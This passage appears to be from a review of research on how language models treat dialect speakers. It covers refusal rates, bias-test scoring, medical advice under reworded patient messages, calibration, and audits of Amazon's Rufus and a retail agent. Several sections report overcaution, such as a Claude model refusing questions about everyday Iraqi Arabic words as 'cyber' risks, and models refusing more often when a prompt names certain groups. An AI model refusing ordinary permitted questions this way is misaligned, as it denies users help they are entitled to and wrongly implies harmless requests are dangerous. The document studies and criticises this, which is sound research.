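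The task was to score each tweet for traits such as laziness and stupidity, and Llama's refusals usually cited rules against profiling or judging people. Many readers would consider refusal the right response. If so, Llama, which refused 39% to 42% of the time, did better than the two models that nearly always complied, and its refusal rate for AAE tweets, three percentage points higher, reflects appropriate extra caution. The gap may also not come from dialect, because the tweets appear to be from the collection in which Harvey and colleagues found more swear words in the AAE versions.

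The refusals in the second study were clearly unwarranted. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tested 27 models on questions in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official writing, and on questions in or about Iraqi Arabic, the everyday speech of tens of millions of people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 7 of the 190 automatically scored questions, including 6 of the 50 on understanding Iraqi Arabic. It refused none in Modern Standard Arabic. The other 26 models, including other Claude models, refused no questions.

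Claude refused the same seven questions in three runs. They asked about everyday Iraqi words, such as *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good") and *chaykhana* ("tea house"). Anthropic's interface labelled each refusal "cyber" and cited restrictions on harmful cybersecurity content. Claude got nearly all the other comprehension questions right, so it would probably have got these right too.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily suggest that the safety system treated ordinary words as abnormal because developers tuned it on text with little or no Iraqi Arabic, but they did not test this explanation. The comparison with Modern Standard Arabic is limited because the standard track had only 20 comprehension questions. If the true refusal rate were the same in both varieties, all six refusals would still fall on the 50 Iraqi questions about one time in eight. The questions were also not matched across the two varieties.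 Asking Claude what the standard Arabic word for "now" means would be a fairer check.

Such a refusal is unhelpful to an Iraqi user, and also misleading because it implies that asking what "tea house" means is dangerous. If the model instead said it didn't know, the user would at least have reason to check a dictionary.

### Words that set off refusals

In other experiments, refusals depended mostly on the model, the task and the social groups that a prompt mentioned. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models three tasks: rating how offensive a text was, rating how polite it was, and deciding whether one sentence followed from another. They asked the models how a certain kind of person, such as a Black person or a Muslim, would do each task. This person was an imagined judge of the text, not the user.

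On average, the models refused 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 1.4% of the logic prompts. Refusals were most common when the prompt mentioned a Black person (14.7% across tasks) or a White person (12.3%), and least common when it mentioned an able-bodied person (4.2%). The high rate for White people suggests that refusals depended on whether the prompt mentioned race as well as on which race it mentioned, as they did for Gemma.

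Refusal rates depended most on the choice of model. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 6% and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. The rate for Qwen's largest model fell from 17% in version 1.5 to zero in version 2.5, but Gemma's rose from 0.2% for the first 7B model to 13% for Gemma 2 9B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that differences earlier studies attributed to the persona may have come from the model or the task.

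*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models by asking them to rewrite hateful text without the hate. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the texts in one collection but 32.5% in another that named social groups far more often. Those mentions may explain the difference, but the second collection could also have been more hateful, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If mentioning a group does trigger refusals, dialect speakers who ask about their own community may be refused more often because of the subject, whatever grammar they use.

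Refusals can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences in English and the same sentences in Swahili. A typical sentence began "A [group] is known for". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, or 3.4%, and none of the Swahili ones. Of the refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity, and the refusal rate reached 17.8% for prompts about a "Black person". Gemini refused no prompts in either language.

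The researchers call all 169 refusals false because the sentence openings are neutral. But another AI model found stereotypes in about 43% of GPT-5.2's English completions and 45% of its Swahili ones, so some of the refusals may have prevented a stereotype. Swahili prompts always got a reply, but it was not always a better one. These prompts came from translation software and contained errors, such as a made-up word for "Sikh". Zhang and colleagues suggest that particular English words trigger the refusals. If so, the result is weak evidence about AAE, where "Black person" is spelled the same as in SAE.

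### How bias tests count a refusal

Researchers can miss refusals. Many detect them with a program that looks for phrases such as "I can't", which may not work well in other languages. In *AfriGuard* (2026), an existing multilingual refusal detector scored below 70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed refusals and false alarms. A detector trained on African languages scored above 90.

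Even in English, a small detail in how refusals are counted can change the result. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. On prompts that asked what action to take, for example on housing, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The researchers' first filter searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals with a curly one. All 20 concerned North Koreans, so the ratio initially appeared to be only 1.15.

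Many bias tests discard refusals and score only the remaining replies. Kashif and colleagues included the refusals and ran seven common tests, three based on word lists or a trained classifier and four that used a language model as a judge. No test identified the gap in refusals. Most of the tests that could distinguish biased replies from unbiased ones scored polite refusals as unbiased, so the group that got more refusals looked better treated. On prompts asking how the model would feel about North Koreans or Americans in everyday situations, one judge rated replies about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans. Including refusals lowered that ratio to 2.03. One word list seemed to detect the gap, but only because it contained the word "can" and the software had split "can't" in a way that produced a match.

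The way a test scores refusals could hide poor service to dialect speakers. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions from SAE users and is condescending in 20 of its answers. It refuses 50 of 100 questions from dialect users and is condescending in 20 of the 50 it answers. If the test counts a refusal as a pass, the rate of condescension is 20% for both groups. If the test discards refusals, the rates are 20% and 40%, but the results omit the 50 refusals. A test that discards refusals would also have missed Claude's mockery of less educated users, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues found by reading the refusals.

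Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers it receives. In their study, the prompts described members of each group but were not written by them, and Llama may have refused the North Korean prompts because of sanctions. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate varied far more by task than by dialect. It refused 64% of Kashif and colleagues' prompts, around 40% of the tweets and 0.04% of the logic prompts, while its refusal rates for AAE and SAE tweets differed by three percentage points.

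### Do models abstain at the right time?

All of these studies count refusals, most of which concern sensitive subjects or the people involved. No study appears to have measured whether models decline the dialect questions they would misread and answer the rest.

The closest study, *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), compares how models handled solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. Most models rarely abstained with an ordinary prompt, but all of them abstained much more with a prompt designed to draw attention to unsolvable problems. With that second prompt, Gemma 4 and the Qwen3 models declined about the same share of unsolvable problems in each language, but they declined more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. The extra refusals therefore gave Greek speakers no added protection against answers to unsolvable problems.

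Two other models in that study had extra training in French or Greek. Each abstained most often in the language of its extra training, whether or not the problem was solvable. Similarly, training a model on a dialect could make it abstain more often with dialect speakers without making its abstentions more informative.

A user's tone may also affect how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes tests in which models had evidence that neither supported nor contradicted a claim. When the user insisted on the claim, the open model gpt-oss abstained 41 percentage points more often than when the user expressed no view, and Qwen3.5 abstained 21 points more often. Gemma's rate barely changed. The insistent message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so that request, rather than the tone, may have caused the increase. If tone matters, a model that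 mistakes a dialect's directness for insistence could abstain too often.

ReDial's 1,216 pairs of SAE and AAE questions would make a direct test fairly simple. A researcher could invite a model to decline whenever it is unsure, then require an answer to every question it declined, and fill in the two-by-two table for each dialect. If the model declined 10% of the questions, there would be about 120 refusals in each version. The share of refusals that prevented a mistake would have to differ by about 13 points between SAE and AAE for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Without the invitation to decline, a model that refused as rarely as GPT-4 did with no biography would refuse only two or three questions, too few to compare.

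## Health questions in patients' own words

A wrong answer about chest pain may keep someone at home during a heart attack. Patients ask because they don't know the answer, so they usually can't check the advice they get. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025), which draws on the experience of people who help patients with limited English get care, suggests teaching patients to check what AI tells them. Until they can, a confidence signal may be their only warning that an answer could be wrong.

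Patients' wording is also very different from that of the medical exams developers often use to test AI. Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, contrast "substernal chest pain radiating to my left arm" with "my chest feels heavy, maybe since last week". They cite a US survey published in 2006 in which 36% of adults had limited health literacy, meaning they struggled to understand and use health information. Such people are more vulnerable to misinformation, according to *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026).

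Language models can often interpret everyday wording. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) describes clinicians watching ChatGPT turn "feels like pins and needles in my arms" into the medical term paraesthesia. But a model that recognizes a symptom may still give different advice to different people who have it.

### The same symptoms, different advice

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages in nine ways meant to preserve the medical content. They added typing errors and extra spaces to imitate the writing of people who struggle with computers or with English. They also added words such as "maybe" for an "uncertain" tone, and words such as "wow" and "really" for a "colourful" one. Four models, including GPT-4, then gave advice.

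Models can change their advice even when the wording stays the same, so the researchers measured that variation and subtracted it. The table shows the remainder in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate test of diagnosis on exam-style cases, and that test did not include the changes of tone.

| Change to the text | Advice on self-care changed | Wrongly switched to self-care | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
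|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 | – |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 | – |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | −7.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | −8.7 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 | −7.7 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 | −8.0 |

The advice on patients' messages was as accurate overall as before, so improvements elsewhere must have offset the new mistakes. Average confidence could therefore have matched accuracy throughout, even though more people who needed care were told to stay at home.

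*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, compared models with people. The group rewrote 100 patient messages to swap the patient's gender, remove it, or make the tone uncertain or colourful. They also turned 100 clinical cases into simulated conversations between doctor and patient, then summarised those conversations. Four models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about each of the 800 texts: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

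The models almost never recommended self-care and nearly always recommended a test or other resource, while the students recommended self-care far more often. Changing the format mainly affected the students, who recommended self-care over 30% more often after reading a summary than after reading the original case, perhaps because the summary had lost important details.

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that gender and tone affected the models more than the students. They used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the rewritten one. But the measure is low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. A model that recommends self-care in 2% of cases and never changes an answer would score 0.14 bits, while a student who recommends it in 40% of cases and changes one answer in ten would score about 0.51. The models' low scores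 on self-care and resources may therefore partly reflect how rarely their answers varied from case to case.

### The 2026 comparison with physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used accuracy, which doesn't have this problem. Ten physicians took part, and the majority view of three of them determined the correct advice for each original case. By that standard, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. If anything, the comparison favours the physicians, because their own votes helped set the correct answers.

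When patients wrote in a colourful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.91. Llama-3.3-70B also lost more accuracy from changes of tone than from changes of gender. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points whatever the change. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest initial accuracy but never lost more than 3.62 points.

A colourful rewrite can change the medical picture, however. Someone who calls a pain "really, really bad" has arguably reported a worse symptom. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. The table shows the change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points, averaged over the two changes of tone and the two changes of gender:

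| | Overall | Self-care | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians were stable largely because the researchers chose cases on which they were, so the real finding is the models' losses. DeepSeek's self-care loss of 0.7 points appears to be a misprint for 10.7, which would fit its overall loss.

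In *Sense and Sensitivity*, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse. *The Medium is the Message* reports that more patients were wrongly told to stay at home, but its error measure counted only switches towards less care. Unusual wording makes advice less stable, but whether the mistakes lead to too much or too little care depends on the model and the question.

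None of the three studies measured confidence. But they asked each model every question three times, so the data could show whether a model's repeated answers disagreed more often when its advice was wrong. If so, a patient could get some warning by asking again.

### Limited health literacy and missing details

Answers can also get worse by leaving out important information, even when they contain no errors. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. The questions had versions with precise medical terms and versions with plainer, less organized wording. The wording also varied between formal and colloquial. Another model scored how much important information each answer left out, from 1 (best) to 5.

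All five models left out more when the question suggested low health literacy, but the average difference was small (0.117 points). Colloquial wording had almost no effect on how much they left out. That is mildly reassuring for dialect speakers, although the questions weren't in dialect.

The models almost never refused or added a string of disclaimers, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. The patient would therefore have seen a fluent, correct answer with no sign that anything was missing. Measuring calibration won't reveal this problem if answers that leave out when to see a doctor still count as correct. In English, the answers became slightly less thorough when the user added "I know you are not a doctor, but...".

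Xu and colleagues then told the models to adapt their language to the user but keep the medical content the same. This improved the score for missing information by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, but made it slightly worse for DeepSeek.

Patients may also leave out details that a diagnosis depends on. Mansouri and colleagues simulated patients who each had two communication barriers, such as forgetting dates, using vague words, panicking or hiding their drinking. Seven open models diagnosed patients in 300 cases. The best model, Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from 84.5% correct diagnoses to 69.2%, and the worst, Mistral-7B, fell from 58.0% to 33.5%. Human doctors would probably do worse with these patients too, but the study didn't compare the models with humans.

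A good doctor would respond to missing details by asking more questions or sounding less sure. The models' replies did include more questions, and conversations grew 34% to 55% longer. But 38.2% of the failures involved not clarifying everyday terms such as "sugar problems", and 18.2% involved settling on a diagnosis too early.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, measured how missing clinical information affects models' confidence. Across 500 medical questions, accuracy fell as the information became less complete, but confidence did not adjust properly, and confident mistakes rose substantially. Some models still answered confidently when none of the options was correct.

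A model can also seem cautious overall but be overconfident in one kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), one model was usually 75% to 85% confident in conditions where it was always right. But when signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it averaged 72.8% confidence and was right in only four of nine trials. Nine trials are too few for a firm estimate, but a patient's vague description of symptoms could easily create this sort of conflict.

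### When the patient's identity changes

In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) measured accuracy and confidence together. They added a sentence such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Catholic" to 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams, leaving the rest of each question unchanged.

Nine models answered each version ten times, and the researchers based confidence on how well the ten answers agreed. With four options, ten identical answers give 100%, while seven Bs and three Cs give 56%. The number isn't a direct estimate of the chance of being right, so the changes matter more than the level. The table shows five of the models, with changes in accuracy and confidence in percentage points:

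| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy, "heterosexual" | Accuracy, "homosexual" | Confidence, "homosexual" | AUROC, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.21% | −0.80 | −1.35 | −1.27 | +0.003 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.43% | −1.40 | −3.05 | −0.13 | −0.009 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.31% | −1.74 | −2.92 | −2.56 | −0.022 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.44% | −2.65 | −7.21 | −5.49 | −0.032 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.57% | −1.65 | −2.62 | −3.43 | −0.007 |

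GPT-4.1-mini is the clearest example of accuracy falling without a similar fall in confidence. It lost three points of accuracy, but its confidence hardly changed. Almost half of that loss also occurred when the added sentence contained "heterosexual", so part of it may come from adding any irrelevant sentence.

Testoni and Calixto's term for the overall result, a "calibration crisis", seems too strong for several of these models. Confidence fell nearly as much as accuracy in GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-70B, and more than accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers rely mainly on the Brier score, which rose by 29% for Llama-3.1-70B and 32% for OpenBioLLM. But lower accuracy can raise the Brier score by itself. If each model had always given its average accuracy as its confidence, the score would still have risen by about 15% and 20% respectively. The small falls in AUROC suggest that both models'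 confidence also became a somewhat less reliable sign of which answers were wrong.

Religion had smaller and less consistent effects. Adding both "Catholic" and "homosexual" lowered accuracy more than adding "homosexual" alone in five of the nine models, and less in the other four.

The problem also appeared when GPT-5.1 had to write its own answers instead of picking from multiple choices. There, "homosexual" lowered its accuracy by 3.81 points and its confidence by 2.29. In one case, it had correctly linked a patient's kidney failure to liver cirrhosis. With the extra sentence, it attributed the failure to HIV, which nothing in the case supported. Its confidence stayed high, so someone relying on the score would have had no reason to question the diagnosis.

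### The missing test of dialect

No study appears to have varied a patient's dialect and measured calibration. Mariya's work measured calibration in Arabic and English, but on medical exam questions rather than patients' own messages. Testoni and Calixto changed who the patient was but did not vary how the patient wrote.

Dialect may have quite different effects from a stated identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested 4,440 questions about whether to seek medical care, along with questions about salaries and the law. A language model rewrote the questions in African American English (AAE), and a native speaker reviewed the results. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". In other versions, the user had a name common among Black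 Americans or said they were Black, or the question followed an earlier conversation from a Black user.

Names and stated identity changed the answers to individual questions in similar ways, with an average correlation of about 0.84. Dialect's effects were less similar to those of the other cues, with a correlation of about 0.49. OLMo2, a small open model, gave noticeably different answers to questions in African American English even though it never guessed from the dialect that the user was Black. A model can therefore respond to the wording itself, which a test based on stated identity could miss.

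Testoni and Calixto's method would work for dialect if AAE speakers rewrote patients' messages. A researcher could then collect ten answers to each version of a message and compare confidence with accuracy. Physicians would also have to check that the correct advice was the same for both versions.

Such a test should include the search step that many chatbots use, because dialect can affect which documents the model receives. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested six search systems on questions from a website where doctors answer patients. They used software to rewrite 4,999 SAE questions in AAE, then had each system search 112,165 replies for the original doctor's reply. A system scored 1 for ranking that reply first, ½ for second and ⅒ for tenth.

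All six systems did worse in AAE, by 0.023 to 0.051 on average. A drop of 0.05 would result if one reply in ten slipped from first place to second. Some rewrites were clumsy, such as "how might can that renal functions be monitored", and Tang and colleagues say that this test probably overstates the effect of dialect. But when they compared real questions that a classifier had labelled as AAE or SAE, the gap was 0.034 to 0.091 and was statistically significant for five of the six systems. The two sets of questions also covered different subjects, so dialect may explain only part of that gap.

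Translating the AAE questions into SAE before searching helped only the weaker systems and did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues' tests on email suggest that a chatbot may not compensate for a bad search by lowering its confidence. When the search missed the right email, the model usually gave a confident answer anyway.

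## Deployed chatbots and real speakers

Shoppers and patients use finished products, which have more parts than the models in most of these tests. A company adds standing instructions, a search through its own documents and filters for unsafe content, and it can change them at any time. Each of these parts can misinterpret what a dialect speaker means. Tests of the model alone don't detect those errors or show the effect of anything the company has built to prevent them.

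Researchers give up a lot of control in field tests. Outsiders can't see the token probabilities of a shop's chatbot, so they can measure its confidence only through hedges, clarifying questions and refusals. When real people write in their own words, a difference between two groups may come from their dialect or from something else about them. Harvey and colleagues controlled the wording and tested it on a real product, Amazon's Rufus. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) instead had real speakers use a test agent.

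### Thirty questions for Rufus

Harvey's team started with 30 questions that Amazon had published as examples for shoppers, such as "What do I need to make a souffle?" and "Where is my order?" Each question appeared in six dialects, counting SAE, and at four levels of formality in each dialect, which made the 720 prompts. The team entered every prompt by hand in Amazon's app and cleared the chat history each time, so that one question couldn't influence the reply to the next.

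They marked a reply "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed not to have some piece of information, and "incorrect" if it got the facts wrong. The standard was fairly lenient, since a reply about a particular product counted as correct if it pointed to relevant text on the product page.

| Dialect, compared with SAE | Incorrect replies | Unsure replies |
|---|---|---|
| Indian English | Significantly more | Significantly more |
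| Singaporean English | Significantly more | Significantly more |
| AAE | Significantly more | No significant rise reported |
| Appalachian English | No significant rise reported | No significant rise reported |
| Chicano English | No significant rise reported | No significant rise reported |

The Chicano English result is weak evidence because the software used to rewrite the questions left many of them unchanged, so in those cases Rufus was answering the same SAE question.

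When questions were in Indian or Singaporean English, Rufus made more mistakes and also expressed doubt more often, as it should. When they were in AAE, it made more mistakes without a detectable increase in doubt. There may have been a small increase, since 30 questions are too few to reveal small differences, however many ways they are reworded. Still, AAE speakers can't count on having had more warnings to go with the additional wrong answers.

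Even the better result for Indian and Singaporean English is incomplete, because the audit counts the two faults separately and can't show whether Rufus gave unsure replies to the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The audit also counts every unsure reply as poor service. That is fair when the question is clear, but when Rufus has misread it, "Can you provide more details?" is the most useful reply short of the right answer.

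### The missing "is"

The most common mistake was to search for other products instead of answering the question, without any expression of doubt. When a question about a product contained its verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus was wrong on 6 of 108 prompts (6%). When the question had a zero copula, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it was wrong on 25 of 36 (69%), each time because it searched for other products.

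A likely reason is that a question without "is" looks like a search. Someone who wants to buy a washable jacket might type "jacket machine washable". Rufus would then have had no basis for signaling uncertainty, because its reading of the words was sensible, though wrong. A page of links to other jackets doesn't look like uncertainty to the shopper either.

The same thing happened when a typing error in one prompt turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs". Rufus replied that these "are known for their vintage aesthetic". A misspelling that forms another word gives a chatbot no visible error to ask about. Typing errors made both faults more common, and prompts that combined dialect with typing errors had the highest rates. However, when all the prompts contained typing errors, only those in Singaporean English got incorrect answers significantly more often than those in SAE, and this comparison used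 30 prompts per dialect.

Harvey and colleagues point out that the cause is narrow enough to fix. Training Rufus to handle the zero copula could greatly improve its service to people who write in AAE or Singaporean English. An easier fix would be to have the chatbot ask, whenever a message on a product page lacks a verb, whether the shopper means this product or wants to see others. Rufus would then give more unsure replies, but it would give them to the kind of message it now gets wrong.

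### A copy of Rufus

Entering 720 prompts by hand is slow, so the researchers also audited an imitation of Rufus. They gave GPT-4o mini instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own, though they couldn't verify this, and sent it 1,620 prompts automatically. The imitation had no access to Amazon's products, so they could check only whether its replies expressed uncertainty.

On identical prompts, the copy and the real Rufus matched more than 90% of the time in whether they gave an unsure reply. If unsure replies are rare, chance could produce similar agreement. Two chatbots that each expressed doubt on a random 5% of prompts would match on 90.5% of them. The pattern across dialects is more informative. The copy ran on a different model from Rufus, yet it too gave unsure replies more often in the dialects than in SAE, and most often when the prompts also had typing errors. So the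 higher rate of unsure replies to dialect users isn't limited to one model. Without the product catalogue, nobody could tell whether the copy asked for clarification when it was needed.

### Why the audit didn't use tweets

Earlier audits mostly reused text that people had written for other purposes. In a test that Harvey and colleagues review, Hofmann and colleagues gave models tweets in AAE and paired versions in SAE, then had them choose adjectives, jobs and criminal sentences for the writers. The models associated AAE with less prestigious jobs and with crime.

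In those pairs, paid workers had often removed the swear words from the SAE version. They also wrote out contractions without being asked, so the SAE tweets are longer and stiffer than what people normally post. One AAE tweet that ends in an insult became a mild remark about pain tolerance followed by "What do you think?" Models tend to respond to hostile text with hostile text, so the insult alone could account for a worse reaction to the AAE version. The researchers suggest that a fairer comparison would be with ordinary tweets by people who don't write in AAE, which are probably about as informal.

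Cleaner pairs would not meet their other objection, that a tweet is not a request. An auditor who tells a model that a tweet's author committed a crime and asks what the sentence should be may learn something about the model's prejudices, but not whether a shopper will get the care instructions for a jacket. This is a serious gap for the study of confidence, because a tweet has no right answer against which to check a model's confidence.

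The team acknowledges that using software to produce the dialect versions of the shopping questions is a weakness. The audit is therefore direct evidence of worse service for text in AAE, but only indirect evidence of worse service for Black Americans. Real shoppers would choose other words, and many would switch to SAE after a bad reply. The researchers regard an audit by speakers of each dialect as the gold standard, but few outsiders can afford one.

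### What has replaced Rufus

The audit's error rates describe an earlier version of the assistant, which ran on a model Amazon had built for shopping. Amazon has since described a system that sends each question to one of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Amazon's own Nova, and in May 2026 it renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping. More than 400 million people used the assistant in a year, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026).

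Newer models may handle "this jacket machine washable" correctly, but the new design makes it easier to misread. Shoppers used to open Rufus by clicking an icon, which signaled that a question was coming. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that the new assistant answers from the ordinary search bar by default. The system must therefore distinguish questions from searches by their wording alone, which Rufus failed to do when the verb was missing. Repeating the 36 zero-copula prompts to check whether the new assistant has the same problem would take an afternoon.

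Misreadings can also do more harm than they used to, because the assistant can now put goods in a shopper's basket. For Amazon Prime members, it can also buy an item automatically once the price falls to a target they have set. They then have 24 hours to cancel free of charge. Like a confidence signal, this gives them a chance to catch a misreading, but only if they read the notification.

### Real speakers and a customer-service agent

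Seshadri and colleagues studied an agent that carries out customers' requests. They used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and 18 retail tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark, three at each of six levels of difficulty. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, choosing the most expensive if there are several. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each read four tasks and typed to the agent in their own words until they were done. A task succeeded only if the shop's database ended up exactly as it should and the agent had given the customer all the information the task called for.

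The American participants were White people who said they mostly speak SAE and Black people who said they mostly speak AAE, about 40 in each age group, except that the researchers could recruit only 22 AAE speakers over 55. The table also shows how often the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the skateboard for the wrong board.

| Age | Success, SAE | Success, AAE | Gap | Wrong details, SAE | Wrong details, AAE |
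|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points | 27.9% | 36.8% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points | 23.2% | 45.8% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 points | 25.2% | 39.0% |

The overall gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With these controls, an SAE speaker's odds of success were about 1.8 times an AAE speaker's, and about 3.5 times among people over 55. The figure for older AAE speakers comes from only 88 or so conversations and could easily be off by ten points, but the gap in that age group is too large to attribute to chance.

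Most of the difference comes from wrong details. The agent gave incomplete or incorrect information about equally often to both groups, and it left out a required action only somewhat more often for AAE speakers. A wrong detail is a bad kind of failure for the customer because the agent truthfully reports that the exchange has gone through, and the customer may not discover the mistake until the package arrives.

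The study can't establish that GPT-4o misread AAE, because the researchers asked people how they usually speak and did not vary what they typed. Participants read their instructions in standard English and may have copied the phrasing. The two groups wrote messages of almost the same length, averaging 12.6 words for SAE speakers and 12.4 for AAE speakers, and were about equally polite. Race and dialect also overlapped completely, since the study had no Black participants who mostly speak SAE.

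The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human users and traced 62% of the failures to the user, 24% to the agent and 11% to both. For example, if a customer mistakenly picks the second most expensive skateboard, the task fails even though the agent did what the customer asked. The researchers don't give this breakdown by dialect, so the agent could account for a large or small share of the gap.

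Either way, the gap is larger than most of the gaps found with rewritten questions, though GPT-4o lost about as much on ReDial. Misunderstandings have many more chances to arise in a conversation of about 15 turns than in a single question, though both sides also have more chances to notice them. If the agent said "I'm exchanging it for the 28-inch board at $180, is that right?" before acting, the customer would have a last chance to catch the error. The study doesn't report how often GPT-4o checked like this, or whether it expressed doubt more often in the conversations that went wrong.

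### A calibration error that concerns the test

Seshadri and colleagues also report an "expected calibration error" of 11.7 for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAE speakers. Despite the name, these figures don't show whether a model's confidence is less reliable in AAE, because they measure something else.

Companies rarely test agents on people. They have a second language model play the customer, which is quick and cheap, and they trust the result. The researchers wanted to know how far that trust is justified. For each level of difficulty i, they compared the agent's success rate with simulated customers, sᵢ(sim), with its success rate with real ones, sᵢ(human), and averaged the differences, weighting each level by its share wᵢ of the human conversations:

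error = Σᵢ wᵢ × |sᵢ(human) − sᵢ(sim)|

This measure uses the ECE formula but replaces the model's confidence in an answer with the agent's success rate in a simulated test. For example, on tasks where the agent succeeded with 60% of simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of real Americans, so a developer who believed the simulation would overestimate the success rate on those tasks by 21 points. The score does not depend on the agent's own confidence.

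The formula ignores whether each error is too high or too low, so the averages matter as well. The researchers chose tasks on which the agent's success with simulated customers averaged 50.0%. SAE speakers succeeded 50.6% of the time, so the simulation was about right for them on average, despite errors at particular levels of difficulty. AAE speakers succeeded only 39.4% of the time, more than 10 percentage points below the simulated average. A company that relied on simulated customers would therefore have overestimated how well it was serving AAE speakers.

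Both figures are partly a result of how the researchers sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times and put it in the hardest group if the agent failed every time. The agent must have failed some of those tasks by chance, and real customers did succeed on 30.8% of them. This sorting would raise the error even if the simulated customers were perfect. It affects both dialects alike, so the difference between 11.7 and 20.3 is better evidence than either number alone.

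The simulated customers were also too courteous. They used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for real people, and asked questions about twice as often. When the researchers added two sentences to the prompt telling the simulation to be sparing with politeness, the error fell by 4.9 points for AAE speakers and rose by 2.4 for SAE speakers, to about 15 and 14, which removed most of the difference. The real customers' results stayed the same, but 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another level of difficulty, so it is hard to say whether the simulation had become more like AAE speakers or the measure had shifted.

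People in India, Kenya and Nigeria succeeded 43.5% to 46.2% of the time, rates between those of the young SAE speakers and the young AAE speakers. None of the differences between countries was statistically significant.

### Asking aloud

Someone who finds spelling hard can speak to a chatbot instead, and Amazon offers a microphone button for this. Speaking avoids typing errors, but speech-recognition software usually converts the words into text before they reach a language model. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) summarizes research showing that commercial speech-recognition systems have made more errors with Black speakers than with White ones. Some failed to recognize the habitual "be" of AAE, so the difference between "he be working" and "he working" can be lost in the transcript.

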